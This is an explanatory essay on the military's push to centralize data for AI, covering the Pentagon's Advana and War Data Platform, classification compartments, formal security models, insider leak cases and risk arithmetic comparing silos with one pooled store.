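# The security tradeoff of centralizing military data for AI

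## How and why armed forces are pooling their data

Centralizing military data means bringing information that units and agencies keep in separate systems onto shared platforms, where many people and programs can use it. Defense ministries have wanted to do this for decades, at first for accounting and planning. Artificial intelligence has made it more urgent, because AI systems learn from large collections of data and are of little use to a commander if they cannot look up what another headquarters has recorded.

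The best documented example is Advana, a Pentagon data platform. By May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) from 437 systems in at least 55 defense and other federal organizations, according to the DoW Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). DoW stands for Department of War, the secondary title that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025. Without Advana, a thief who wanted all of that data would have to break into the 437 systems one by one. But each of those systems needs its own defenses, and an agency can neglect a small one for years without anybody noticing. It is therefore unclear whether pooling leaves an armed force more or less exposed, or whether modern access controls make up for the barriers that pooling removes.

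A silo is a data store that one unit or agency controls and that others cannot easily search. A shared store gathers data from many silos and gives many users access through one system. The systems that feed it are its source systems. Poisoning means planting false or altered data so that a model or retrieval system behaves as an attacker wants. Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of data out of a system, which can go unnoticed for a long time because the owner still has the original. A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. The blast radius is how much an attacker can reach, or how much stops working, after one component fails or an intruder gets in.

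### Why the data sat in silos

Some of the separation was deliberate. Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a security clearance must also need the information for their work, and a separate system with its own list of users is a crude but workable way to enforce that. Much of the separation, though, arose because each service and command had its own software and formats, and the companies that sold the software had little reason to make it compatible with anyone else's. The Defense Innovation Board noted in *Building a DoD Data Economy*, published in January 2024, that an open system often meant lost revenue for the contractor.

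The board, a panel of outside advisers under Michael Bloomberg, had spent 90 days talking to almost 100 data leaders in the department. It learned that in some situations the US Postal Service was still the Pentagon's fastest and most reliable way to transfer large amounts of data, and that copying data onto hard drives or DVDs was the quickest way to combine material from different networks. Users told the board that they depended too much on personal connections to get access to data. A naval architect reported that the vast majority of towing-tank data from before the 1990s existed only as paper reports and printed graphs.

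Security concerns also kept data separate. One service member said that airmen would bring in ideas for apps, some already coded. The cyber staff would ask what would happen if the Russians got into the database, and everyone would go back to pen and paper. The board listed this among the complaints of frustrated users, but the cyber staff's question is reasonable.

AI makes scattered data a bigger problem, partly because of how models are trained. In training, a model works through many examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A model trained on one depot's records learns that depot's habits, so developers want examples from many places, in matching formats and with consistent labels. The general-purpose models that the Pentagon buys from commercial companies are already trained, but on material that has little to do with war. In an interview for DefenseScoop's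 *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026), Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said this is why they tend to underperform on military tasks. Without properly tagged data, he said, the department falls back on "poorly structured local datasets."

The other use is retrieval, in which a model looks up documents when someone asks a question, so it need not be trained on them. Retrieval requires less data preparation than training, but it needs live connections to the documents and a way to tell which ones the user is allowed to see. GAMECHANGER, an AI-supported search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, was an early Pentagon tool of this general kind. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) said it often cut research time from months to hours. In June 2026 the office moved policy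 search to GenAI.mil, the portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models.

### From audit tool to War Data Platform

Advana, short for "advancing analytics," began with the staff of the Pentagon's chief financial officer, who had to pull figures from thousands of business systems that could not exchange data, according to DefenseScoop's *Future of Advana data platform unclear* (2025). Meanwhile, Congress had required a department-wide data repository in the defense act for fiscal year 2018 to make the department's business operations more transparent.

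*Creating Data Advantage* (2021), a May 2021 memorandum from the office of Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, gave the Advana platform its political mandate. It contains five "data decrees." The first makes all defense data "an enterprise resource," meaning that it belongs to the whole Department of Defense and not to the unit that collected it. Components must list their data in a common catalog, let other systems read it through automated interfaces, and store it independently of particular hardware or software. The fifth decree requires security measures that follow good industry practice, including authentication, access management, encryption and monitoring. Hicks also gave the department's chief data officer access to all its data and made Advana the single authoritative platform for the secretary, the deputy secretary and their principal staff. Using a different platform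 required approval.

Advana had about 20,000 users across 42 organizations within months of a push in 2021, and more than 72,000 by 2023, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025). The Defense Innovation Board counted 111,000 registered accounts in January 2024. American troops used the platform to coordinate munitions deliveries to Ukraine with European partners. Growing use strained the system. In June 2024 the CDAO, which had taken over the program, paused development to strengthen the architecture and planned to split Advana into one part for urgent and often classified military needs and another for slower business records.

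That plan broke down in 2025, when the office lost nearly 60 percent of its workers, including two of its top architects, and the Pentagon shelved the contract meant to fund the rebuilding. Officials told Defense One that data was already "returning to 'silos'" as commanders held on to it. Pooling data takes constant work, because when the staff who maintain the connections leave, people go back to keeping their own files and telephoning each other.

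### The orders of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarized for contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Two of them changed how the Pentagon handles data. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) sent to every command and agency, revives the decrees of 2021, which the board had found hard to put into practice, and adds means of enforcing them.

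Each military department and component must keep a catalog of what data it has, which interfaces its systems offer and how to get access. The catalogs are federated, meaning that each holder maintains its own and others can consult it. They have to cover all classification levels, and components had 30 days to hand over what they had. Intelligence data was to get parallel treatment within the same period. The CDAO may then direct the release of any department data to "cleared users with valid purpose," consistent with security guidelines. A component that refuses one of the office's requests has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who settles the matter or passes it up to the deputy secretary. The under secretary also runs a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

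Need-to-know still applies, since the recipient must hold a clearance and have a valid purpose, though Hegseth does not define one. Under the older custom, a unit could delay a request, and the person asking had to find a senior official willing to intervene. Now a unit that refuses must explain why within a week to the official who oversees the CDAO, an office the Pentagon had placed under the research and engineering directorate the year before. The exemption for statutes protects less than it may seem to, because much day-to-day security practice rests on the department's own instructions.

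In the other memorandum, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg split Advana into three programs. The War Data Platform took over the core, the layer where data from different systems meet, with orders to expand it so that AI agents and other applications across the department could use it. Advana for Financial Management kept the accounting work. A third team had to sort through everything else that users had built on the old platform and move it or close it. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, explained the split in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that Advana had collected many tools that did not serve the whole department and that no AI system would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order."

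### The programs in late 2026

By mid-2026 the War Data Platform drew on more than 700 data sources, and Accenture Federal Services had won a contract worth up to $821 million over five years to integrate it. DefenseScoop also reported plans to extend the platform's infrastructure in classified domains and to build secure pathways between networks at different classification levels. The financial work is further along. Officials picked 70 critical systems that hold most of the department's financial data and set up recurring feeds from them, as Vincent described in *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (2026). Databricks software takes in the data, and Palantir's Foundry then reconciles the transactions.

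In September the Department of War announced that the platform had received a clean opinion on its internal controls over financial reporting. The accountant's opinion is about whether the figures are reliable, and it gives little idea of how well the platform would resist an intruder. In May the inspector general had found that the controls on incoming non-financial data were ineffective.

In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term for AI. Its existing programs continue, including the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform for command and control and combining intelligence. The Pentagon would not confirm who was running Maven, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, and the office's website now names only its two most senior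 officials. This makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible for the data in a system that much of the force relies on.

The U.S. Army has gone furthest in compelling its organizations to pool data. *Army Data Modernization and Centralization to Vantage* (2025), issued by its chief information officer, ordered all Army organizations to start moving their business and readiness data to Vantage, one of seven approved Army data platforms, to feed AI systems there and elsewhere. Commands had 90 days to submit a plan and until March 31, 2026, to complete the move. They could request an exception, and the Army would consider cybersecurity risk among other factors in deciding. In April 2026 the Army added a Data Operations Center to handle requests from soldiers who cannot reach data on another network or behind another security boundary. "We're going to knock that boundary down," its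 director, Colonel Reginald Evans, told a conference (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*).

Other parts of the forces keep more control over their own data. A Marine Corps directive of December 2026 makes "associate data officers" responsible for the Corps' data domains and has them appoint stewards, according to *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* (Harper, 2026). This arrangement is compatible with a common catalog and leaves somebody close to the data in charge of it.

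### The case for pooling

Officials who favor pooling argue mainly that it saves time. Cameron Stanley, the head of the AI office, said in June 2026 that during the American military operation Epic Fury, the War Data Platform took in dozens of new data feeds in real time as the combatant command asked for them. The Army's center says that problems that once took perhaps two months to solve now take days. Planners also expect an enemy in a large war to attack supply lines. A commander who has to reroute fuel and ammunition under fire wants stock figures from every depot at once, without having to telephone each one.

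Cost is another argument for pooling data. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's comptroller, told Vincent that the department could not modernize all its old financial systems within two years, so it was copying their data into the platform and conducting the audit there. This approach is appealing after eight failed attempts at a clean audit. A shared platform can also replace older tools. In Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), the AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data. Fewer systems may be easier to defend, but that claim needs separate evidence.

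Hegseth put the case most strongly, writing in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and that the department must approach risk tradeoffs as if it were at war. In a speech that week, he said that the Pentagon now treated barriers to data sharing as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The point has force because people can die when a unit lacks a warning that another agency already holds, and security audits don't record those deaths.

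But Hegseth's sentence is a judgment about AI adoption in general, and the unclassified strategy doesn't estimate the damage if pooled data were stolen or corrupted. The evidence for the benefits comes mostly from the people who run the programs. Jensen, who thinks the integration is necessary, asked why contracts worth billions had still not produced an integrated set of data for operations and planning. At least some of the gain in speed is therefore still a forecast, although the connections that create the exposure already exist.

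US allies are taking similar steps. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in March 2025, for the command that runs the alliance's operations. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the British government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would link sensors, weapons and decision-makers across the services. The British plan is mainly about connecting systems and could go ahead without a central data warehouse.

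### Four things that centralizing can mean

Stanley has described the aim of the War Data Platform as a "single pane, or single repository of truth." A pane lets users view data that may be stored in many places, while a repository stores the data itself. People use "centralizing" for both designs and for two other arrangements, and an armed force can adopt any one of the four without the others.

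The simplest way to pool data is to store it in one place. Advana for Financial Management does roughly this, copying data from many systems into one environment. An intruder who gets in can steal a great deal at once, and a fault there can interrupt everyone's work. Hurst chose copying because the department could not fix the old systems in time, so the same records now exist in both the weak originals and the new store, and defenders have to guard both.

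A single means of search and access can leave the data in the source systems, with a catalog and a set of interfaces that let users find and fetch it. If the search service goes down, the source systems keep working. One risk is how much a single account can reach. Another is the aggregation problem, in which facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Fuel orders, leave cancellations and a request for Arctic clothing may each reveal little, but together they could point to a planned deployment. The catalog alone would also show an intruder which systems are worth attacking.

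A force can also store its data in many places but run them all from one control plane, the shared software that manages identities, permissions, keys and configuration for a cloud platform. Whoever captures the control plane can grant themselves access to everything it manages or lock out the rightful users, wherever the data is stored. In his memorandum, Feinberg took a small step toward separating control by ordering a dedicated control plane for financial management within 30 days, so that the comptroller would have "the same independence and control as a Service."

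The last arrangement is to train one model on all the data. The model's weights then store information from the documents without their permissions, so a model trained on files at several levels of secrecy has no built-in record of which users may see what. An error planted in one source can also affect the answers every user gets. Retrieval avoids some of these problems by leaving the documents where a system can still check permissions, but the Pentagon has also considered letting companies train models on classified data.

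Hegseth's strategy is mainly federated. He ordered the components that hold the data to keep federated catalogs of it, and he did not order a single physical warehouse anywhere in the unclassified text. The War Data Platform and the Army's move to Vantage go further toward centralization by bringing data into a common environment.

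## How compartments limited damage, and what they cost

Armed forces divided their secrets long before they had computers, so that one spy or careless clerk could give away only part of them. The American system has several layers, and different people control each one.

The broadest layer is the classification level. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials mark information Confidential if they would expect a leak to damage national security, Secret if they would expect the damage to be serious, and Top Secret if exceptionally grave. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may classify something for the first time. Anyone who copies or summarizes the material has to carry the marking over.

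A clearance means an agency has investigated somebody and trusts them with information up to a certain level. To see that information, they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and meet the need-to-know rule. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981), written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, calls the ban on showing secrets to people without the right clearance a mandatory control. Need-to-know is discretionary, because whoever holds a document has to judge whether the colleague asking for it has a good reason.

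For the most sensitive subjects, officials replace that judgment with a list of names. A compartment is a set of secrets that only the people on its list may see. In Landwehr's example, someone with a Top Secret clearance cannot read a document marked "SECRET, NUCLEAR" without being on the nuclear list. If a document belongs to two compartments, its readers must be on both lists.

The United States has two main kinds of compartments. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is intelligence whose release could expose how the government got it, for example by identifying an agent. The director of national intelligence oversees the rules for it, and people may normally read it only in specially protected rooms. Special access programs apply similar restrictions to other secrets, including new weapons. Only the president, a few cabinet-level officials and their principal deputies can create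 one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level would not protect it. They must also keep the number of programs to an absolute minimum and review each one every year.

Under the Obama administration's order, any agency that has received classified information may give it to another agency whose staff meet the conditions for access, unless an agency has marked the document as requiring permission to share. The order treats the whole Department of Defense as a single agency for this purpose, with an exception for intelligence sources and methods, so it does little to stop the military services from pooling their information.

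### What a compartment can contain

Suppose a command runs ten secret weapons programs, each with its own data store and 20 staff. A spy in one program, a thief with one employee's password, or a careless employee who emails the wrong person can expose only that program's files. If the command moves everything into a shared store that all 200 people can search, any one of them can expose all ten programs. Separate stores also help after a leak, because investigators start with 20 suspects instead of 200.

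The protection depends on keeping the access lists short and separate. A general who supervises all ten programs is on every list, and in practice so is a technician who maintains all ten systems. Compartments also have little effect on the likelihood of a breach, which depends on how many people and systems could cause one.

Paper files helped enforce need-to-know because somebody had to open a safe and hand over a file, and anyone going through the whole safe risked being seen. Landwehr warned in 1981 that computers would remove this obstacle, since they keep directories of what they hold and people can copy files without taking the originals. Unless the system enforced need-to-know, a user might secretly look through everything at or below their clearance, which he called the browsing problem. He also thought a well-built computer system could be stricter than paper, for instance by stopping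 the recipient of a document from forwarding it.

### Rules for secrecy and rules for accuracy

In the late 1960s, computer scientists began turning the paper rules into mathematics so that people with different clearances could share a computer. The US Air Force sponsored more of this work in the 1970s. The best-known result is the model that Bell and LaPadula began to develop at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973).

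In this model, a security level consists of a sensitivity level and a set of compartments. One security level dominates another if its sensitivity is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. Top Secret with no compartments does not dominate Secret with the nuclear compartment, so the Top Secret reader in Landwehr's example cannot open the file.

The model has two main rules. Under "no reading up," a user may read a file only if the user's level dominates the file's. Under "no writing down," a user may write to a file only if the file's level dominates the one at which the user is working. The writing rule protects against altered software. An officer might run a program that somebody has altered to secretly copy Top Secret text into an unclassified file, and the rule blocks the copy even if nobody spots the alteration. A trustworthy officer with a Top Secret clearance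 can still write an unclassified memo by logging in at a lower level first.

These controls do not keep data accurate. According to Purdue University's *Access Control* lecture notes, people must read a secret to leak it but can introduce bad data without reading anything. The Biba model therefore extends Bell and LaPadula's work by giving users and files a separate integrity level, meaning how far others can rely on them, and reversing the rules.

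| Model | A user may read a file if | A user may write to a file if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula, for secrecy | the user's secrecy level dominates the file's | the file's secrecy level dominates the user's |
| Biba, for integrity | the file's integrity level dominates the user's | the user's integrity level dominates the file's |

"No reading down" keeps an important program from relying on doubtful data, and "no writing up" keeps doubtful users from changing important data. Integrity levels need their own labels, separate from those for secrecy. If an administrator uses one label for both, a user can read a file only when their levels are equal, because secrecy requires the user's level to be at least as high as the file's and integrity requires it to be at least as low. Ray (2018) concludes in lecture notes for Colorado State University that no information can then move between levels.

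A shared store is hard to handle under either model. For example, a logistics command might collect three feeds in one place and treat the whole store as a single file.

| Feed | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel counts that contractors type in at a depot | Unclassified | Low |
| The navy's sailing schedule | Secret | High |
| A spy's report on which ports an enemy plans to mine | Top Secret | Medium |

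The program that delivers the spy's report runs at Top Secret and cannot write to a store with a lower classification, so the store has to be Top Secret too. The depot contractors then cannot look up the fuel counts they entered an hour ago. The program that delivers those counts has low integrity and cannot write to a store with higher integrity, so the store must also have low integrity. The software that chooses routes for fuel tankers has high integrity, so it may not read from the store. If the command follows both sets of rules strictly, only people with Top Secret clearances can use the store, and they cannot use it for anything important.

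ADEPT-50, a shared Pentagon computer system of the late 1960s, had a milder version of this problem. It gave each new file the highest classification level of anything the user had opened since logging in, so the level could only rise during a session. Landwehr noted that this could lead people to overclassify files and then routinely downgrade them, which would make a mistaken or malicious downgrade harder to notice.

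The usual way to keep compartments in a shared store is to label each record separately and have a program show users only the records they may see. But a program that reads at every level and writes answers at lower ones breaks the rule against writing information to a lower level. Bell and LaPadula exempted "trusted subjects" from this rule, and Landwehr complained that their model gave little guidance on which programs deserved that trust. The safety of every compartment then depends on the program and on the people who attach the labels.

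A mathematical proof doesn't settle whether a system is secure, either. Developers cited Bell and LaPadula's "Basic Security Theorem" as a reason for confidence in systems built on their model. The theorem is, in essence, that a system that starts out secure and never takes an insecure step stays secure. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean reversed the model's writing rule so that users could copy secrets into unclassified files, then proved the same theorem for the altered model. The theorem holds for almost any definition of "secure." Someone still has to check that the definition is sensible and that the real system meets it.

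### Harmless facts that add up

Both models assume that each file already has the right label. The aggregation problem undermines that assumption. In Landwehr's example, a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon" might each be unclassified but might be Top Secret together.

Under section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, U.S. officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. The rule works well enough for a report, because the author assembles the pieces and can ask a security officer about the result. In a searchable store, the compilation may not exist until someone types a query, so no official will have had a chance to review it. Landwehr also anticipated this, writing that one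 query could combine sources in ways that would be infeasible by hand.

Officials have tried to make these judgments earlier. The previous executive order had the same rule, and under it the US Navy told the staff who write its classification guides to consider compilation because of the large volume of data on its networks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Department of the Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025), a memorandum from the chief information officer, requires the service to establish how sensitive its data is, including metadata and finished data products, and to assess the risks of combining it. The same office ordered the Army's move to Vantage. In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, advised agencies to assess the nature of an AI system before allowing classified information on it, and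 to include security and classification staff in that discussion along with the technical staff (ISOO, 2026).

It is hard to say in advance when a collection of harmless facts becomes secret. A standard example is the telephone directory of a secret agency. Anyone may look up one entry, but the whole book is classified. A computer can count how many entries each user has looked up and stop them at a limit. But the limit is a guess, and two users can get around it by combining their lists.

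A user can also work out a fact that the system would refuse to show. In an example from InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases*, users may query student records for counts and totals but not for anyone's grades. A user who knows that Baker is a woman studying electrical engineering asks how many women study it, and the answer is one. The user then asks for the sum of their grade averages, and the answer is 2.5. Both queries are allowed, but together they reveal that Baker's grade average is 2.5.

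The same trick would work on a munitions database that shows regional totals and hides the stock at each depot. Refusing to answer questions about very small groups would not prevent it. Suppose a region has 940 missiles, and the total for all its depots except the one at the port is 900. Both answers cover large groups, but subtracting one from the other shows that the port has 40. Keeping the data in separate systems makes such comparisons slower, because the questioner needs access to several systems and has to match their records. Planners want to remove that same inconvenience.

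### What the 9/11 Commission found

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, made the strongest public case against compartments in its 2004 report. It called human and systemic resistance to sharing information the biggest obstacle to analysis that draws on all sources. In January 2000, for example, the National Security Agency (NSA) had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. The NSA had not distributed the information, and nobody asked for it, though it was available on request. In other cases, agencies sent information only through a compartmented channel, or someone asked for it but the holder could not share it.

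The commission's main argument was that need-to-know works only if officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. An analyst who has never heard of a report cannot explain why they need it, and the person holding the report may not realize that someone else needs it. The commission added that officials risked criminal or administrative penalties for sharing too much but no punishment for sharing too little. It wanted to replace the "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one.

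The al Hazmi case is weaker evidence against compartments than it may seem, because an analyst who asked for the information could have had it. Analysts lacked a way to learn that it existed. A searchable catalog might have solved that problem without giving anyone more access to the information itself.

The commission's own proposal was fairly cautious. Each agency would keep its database, which the others could search. Writers would separate a report's substance from its sources and methods, so that the substance could circulate widely. Users could request more detail, and the network would grant or refuse each request under set rules and record it. The commission wanted these controls to apply to the data itself rather than to the network as a whole.

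Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the act created the post of director of national intelligence and required what became the Information Sharing Environment, a program to help agencies share information about terrorism. Many agencies widened access in the following years, some without the checks on individual records and users that the commission had described.

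### Manning and the diplomatic cables

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad. In 2010 she gave military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 State Department cables to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents.

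Manning had a clearance and was allowed to use SIPRNet, the military's shared network for information up to Secret. After the 2001 attacks, the State Department had made many of its cables available there to soldiers and other officials, and it relied on the receiving agencies to control their own users. As a result, Manning, whose job was to study armed groups in eastern Baghdad, could open diplomatic reports from almost anywhere in the world. She used a program to download the cables automatically and carried files out on a rewritable disc labeled as music. Nobody noticed how much she was downloading. A supervisor had recorded concerns about her emotional state in memos, but she kept her access.

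The classification level limited the damage, since none of the cables was Top Secret. Need-to-know failed as a barrier within the Secret level because the cable database did not enforce it.

Afterwards, the State Department cut the database off from SIPRNet, which also shut out people who used it for their work. The Pentagon disabled writing to removable media on most of the network's computers, and this restriction closed the route that Manning had used. In 2011 President Obama ordered agencies that use classified computer networks to set up programs to detect insider threats. A user could still read far more than their job required.

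### Snowden and the administrator's access

Edward Snowden worked for contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, for much of that time as a system administrator. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of documents about the agency's surveillance programs. The House intelligence committee later said he had removed about 1.5 million documents. The number he passed on has never been clear.

Snowden's case has less to do with the shift toward sharing information. Administrators move files, repair accounts and make backups, so they often have technical access to material they have no reason to read. Snowden could copy documents in bulk without a second person's approval, and according to US officials, the Hawaii site had not yet installed newer software for monitoring insiders. Some internal boundaries may still have limited his access, since he told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had taken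 his last job, with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, to gain access to lists of machines the NSA had hacked.

The NSA then introduced a two-person rule for sensitive administrative work and said it would cut the number of system administrators by about 90 percent by automating their tasks. Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had still not effectively reduced the number of users with privileged access. A centralized store also needs administrators. It may need fewer than the silos did in total, but each can probably reach more data.

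### Teixeira and the ignored warnings

By 2023 agencies had had a decade to learn from the Manning and Snowden leaks, but Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, still spent about a year posting secrets to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform. At first he typed the secrets out, but around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents he had taken home, some marked Top Secret. The FBI arrested him that April, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

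Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit, and for that work he had a clearance for Top Secret and SCI material and an account on JWICS, the government's main network for information at that level. The Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691)* (2023) explains why he could read so much. Some personnel believed that a clearance and an account gave users approval to examine anything they could find on JWICS. The unit also encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. The inspector general considered the briefings improper, writing that a technician needs access to the system but not to the intelligence on it.

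Colleagues noticed what Teixeira was doing, and more than once:

- In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on restricted sites. His supervisor heard about it and nobody wrote it down.
- In September, a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had destroyed it.
- In October, he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with what seemed to be secret material. Superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives."
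- In January 2023, a colleague caught him looking at intelligence again. Security officials then received a much-reduced account of the concerns, without the memoranda that the unit had written.

The inspector general concluded that three people in the unit had intentionally failed to report what they knew. Some members feared that security officials would "overreact." If any of the three had come forward, the leak might have ended several months sooner. Nobody monitored the printers, and on night shifts Teixeira's three-person crew was sometimes alone in the building. The crew's main tasks on those shifts were to watch the air conditioning and answer the telephone.

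Much of this was due to a badly run unit, but the inspector general also found a problem with the rule itself. A 1995 presidential order defines need-to-know as a decision that an authorized holder of information makes about the person who wants it. The inspector general thought this was no longer sufficient because so much classified material is now digital. On a network, a reader can open a document without asking anyone, so there may be no holder to make the decision. Landwehr had described this browsing problem 42 years earlier, and here it occurred on a Top Secret network.

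The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander (MPR News, *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members*, 2023). The Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units. It has since required random quarterly inspections of people entering and leaving certain vaults and open-storage rooms, a rule that the Department of the Air Force (2025) renewed in August. Such inspections might well have caught Teixeira with a bag full of printouts, but they do not affect what a technician can open on a screen.

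### Spies who were on the list

Aldrich Ames, one of the most damaging spies in American history, operated inside a compartment. He was a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, when he headed the counterintelligence branch in the division that dealt with the Soviet Union. His job was to look for signs that the agency's Soviet agents had been exposed, so he knew who many of them were. He betrayed nearly all the important ones, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten people. A compartment limits how many subjects one traitor can reach, but it cannot protect its contents from its own members, and a list of names that fits on a sheet of paper can be worth more than a million routine files.

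The CIA responded to the losses by making its compartments smaller. From 1986 it told far fewer people about new Soviet cases, and the agents in those cases fared better. This is limited evidence for compartments, because Ames left for a post in Rome that summer and might not have learned about the new cases anyway. Investigators also could not use the access lists to identify him quickly. When they finally counted the CIA employees who had known about the lost agents, they had nearly 200 names, and the FBI did not arrest Ames until 1994.

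Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, complicates the arguments on both sides. His counterintelligence posts gave him legitimate access to many of the secrets he sold, so no access list would have kept him from them. But he also used the Automated Case Support system, the bureau's shared database of investigations, to check whether anyone suspected him by searching for his own name and address. The system recorded such searches, but the FBI did not routinely review the records. Hanssen later told investigators that any clerk in the bureau could have found sensitive material in the system.

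## When one large store is safer than many small ones

Compartments limit the damage from a breach, but a force with hundreds of small systems will defend some of them badly. Moving the data into one shared store can reduce losses if the store is hard enough to break into. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how hard that has to be.

### Comparing average losses

Suppose a force has N silos, each holding data whose theft would cause damage v. Each year, an intruder has a probability p of breaking into a given silo and copying everything in it. The expected, or average, yearly loss is then Npv.

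The force now moves all the data into one store and closes the silos. The yearly probability that an intruder breaches the store is q, and a successful intruder gets everything. Because of the aggregation problem, the combined data may be worth more to an enemy than the separate parts, by a factor of k. The expected loss is qkNv, so pooling lowers it only if q is below p/k.

The table uses N = 100, p = 2 percent and v = 1. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real force.

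| Arrangement | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Expected yearly loss | Chance of losing everything in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 silos, p = 2% | 87% | 2 | Almost zero |
| One store, q = 1%, k = 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| One store, q = 1%, k = 3 | 1% | 3 | 1% |
| One store, q = 0.67%, k = 3 | 0.67% | 2 | 0.67% |

The force with silos has a breach in most years, but its chance of losing seven or more silos in the same year is only about 0.4 percent. The force with one store loses nothing in most years, but its 1 percent yearly risk of losing everything adds up to about 18 percent over 20 years. If combining the data triples its value, the store has to be three times as hard to breach as an average silo to keep the expected loss the same.

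Minimizing the average loss may also be the wrong goal, because a force that can tolerate losing two silos a year might not survive losing all its war plans once. *Efficient Cyber Risk* (Brolley, Cimon and Riordan, 2020) models hackers and financial platforms, and counts the harm to a customer as the square of what a hacker steals from each platform. By that rule, the average harm per year in the example is 2 for the silos and 100 for the store, even with k at 1. The store would need a q of 0.02 percent to match the silos.

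### Richer targets and bigger budgets

In the model, p and q are fixed, but attackers choose their targets. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) works through a case in which a small organization stops 75 percent of attacks and a large provider stops 99.9 percent. If each faces one attack, the small organization should hand its security to the provider. But if the provider faces more than 287 attacks for every one on the small organization, its chance of stopping them all drops below 75 percent, and the small organization would have been safer alone.

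That calculation assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently. This probably overstates the provider's risk, since a provider that has caught one malicious email can block the next thousand copies. Geer and colleagues also point out that several barriers in a row favor the defender. If an intruder must pass three independent barriers and each stops 90 percent of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets through.

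In Brolley and colleagues' model, hackers keep spending on an attack until further effort is no longer worth the money. Their equations imply that the probability of a breach is one minus the ratio of security to the value of the prize, as long as the prize is the larger of the two. A store holding 100 times as much data therefore needs 100 times as much security to keep the probability the same. Combining the defense budgets of 100 silos provides exactly that much if k is 1 and a dollar buys the same protection at any scale. If k is 3, the pooled budget has to buy about three times as much protection for the same money for the force to break even. This is only a rough guide, because a foreign intelligence service doesn't weigh costs the way a thief does.

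Pooled money probably does buy more security, because it can pay for analysts to watch a network all night, which a small unit cannot afford. But large organizations are also slower to patch flaws. In data on 300 companies that Geer and colleagues cite, the large ones took a median of 47 days longer than the small ones to patch half of the flaws that attackers had not yet exploited, and 157 days longer to patch three-quarters.

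### Silos that fail together, and silos that never close

The chance of losing all 100 silos is near zero only if their risks are independent. If they run the same software, one flaw may open all of them. Suppose each silo's 2 percent risk consists of a 1 percent risk of its own and a 1 percent risk that a shared flaw exposes every silo in the same year. The chance of losing everything is then 1 percent, the same as for the store. A thief who empties every silo can also combine the contents, so if k is 3, the silos' expected loss rises to about 4, compared with 3 for the store.

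Hospitals provide some evidence that separate data stores can share the same risks. Marti (2024), in *Competition and Cybercrime*, studied about 4,200 American hospitals and the companies that supply their patient-record software. When the share of a vendor's other hospitals that had a criminal breach in a year rose by one percentage point, a hospital's own risk of one rose by about 12 percent. Marti found no clear effect for breaches caused by mistakes. Criminals may reuse an attack on every customer of the same vendor, or some vendors may simply sell bad software, but in both cases the hospitals' risks are less independent than they look. Among hospitals that shared records through a common exchange, the equivalent rise was about 2 percent.

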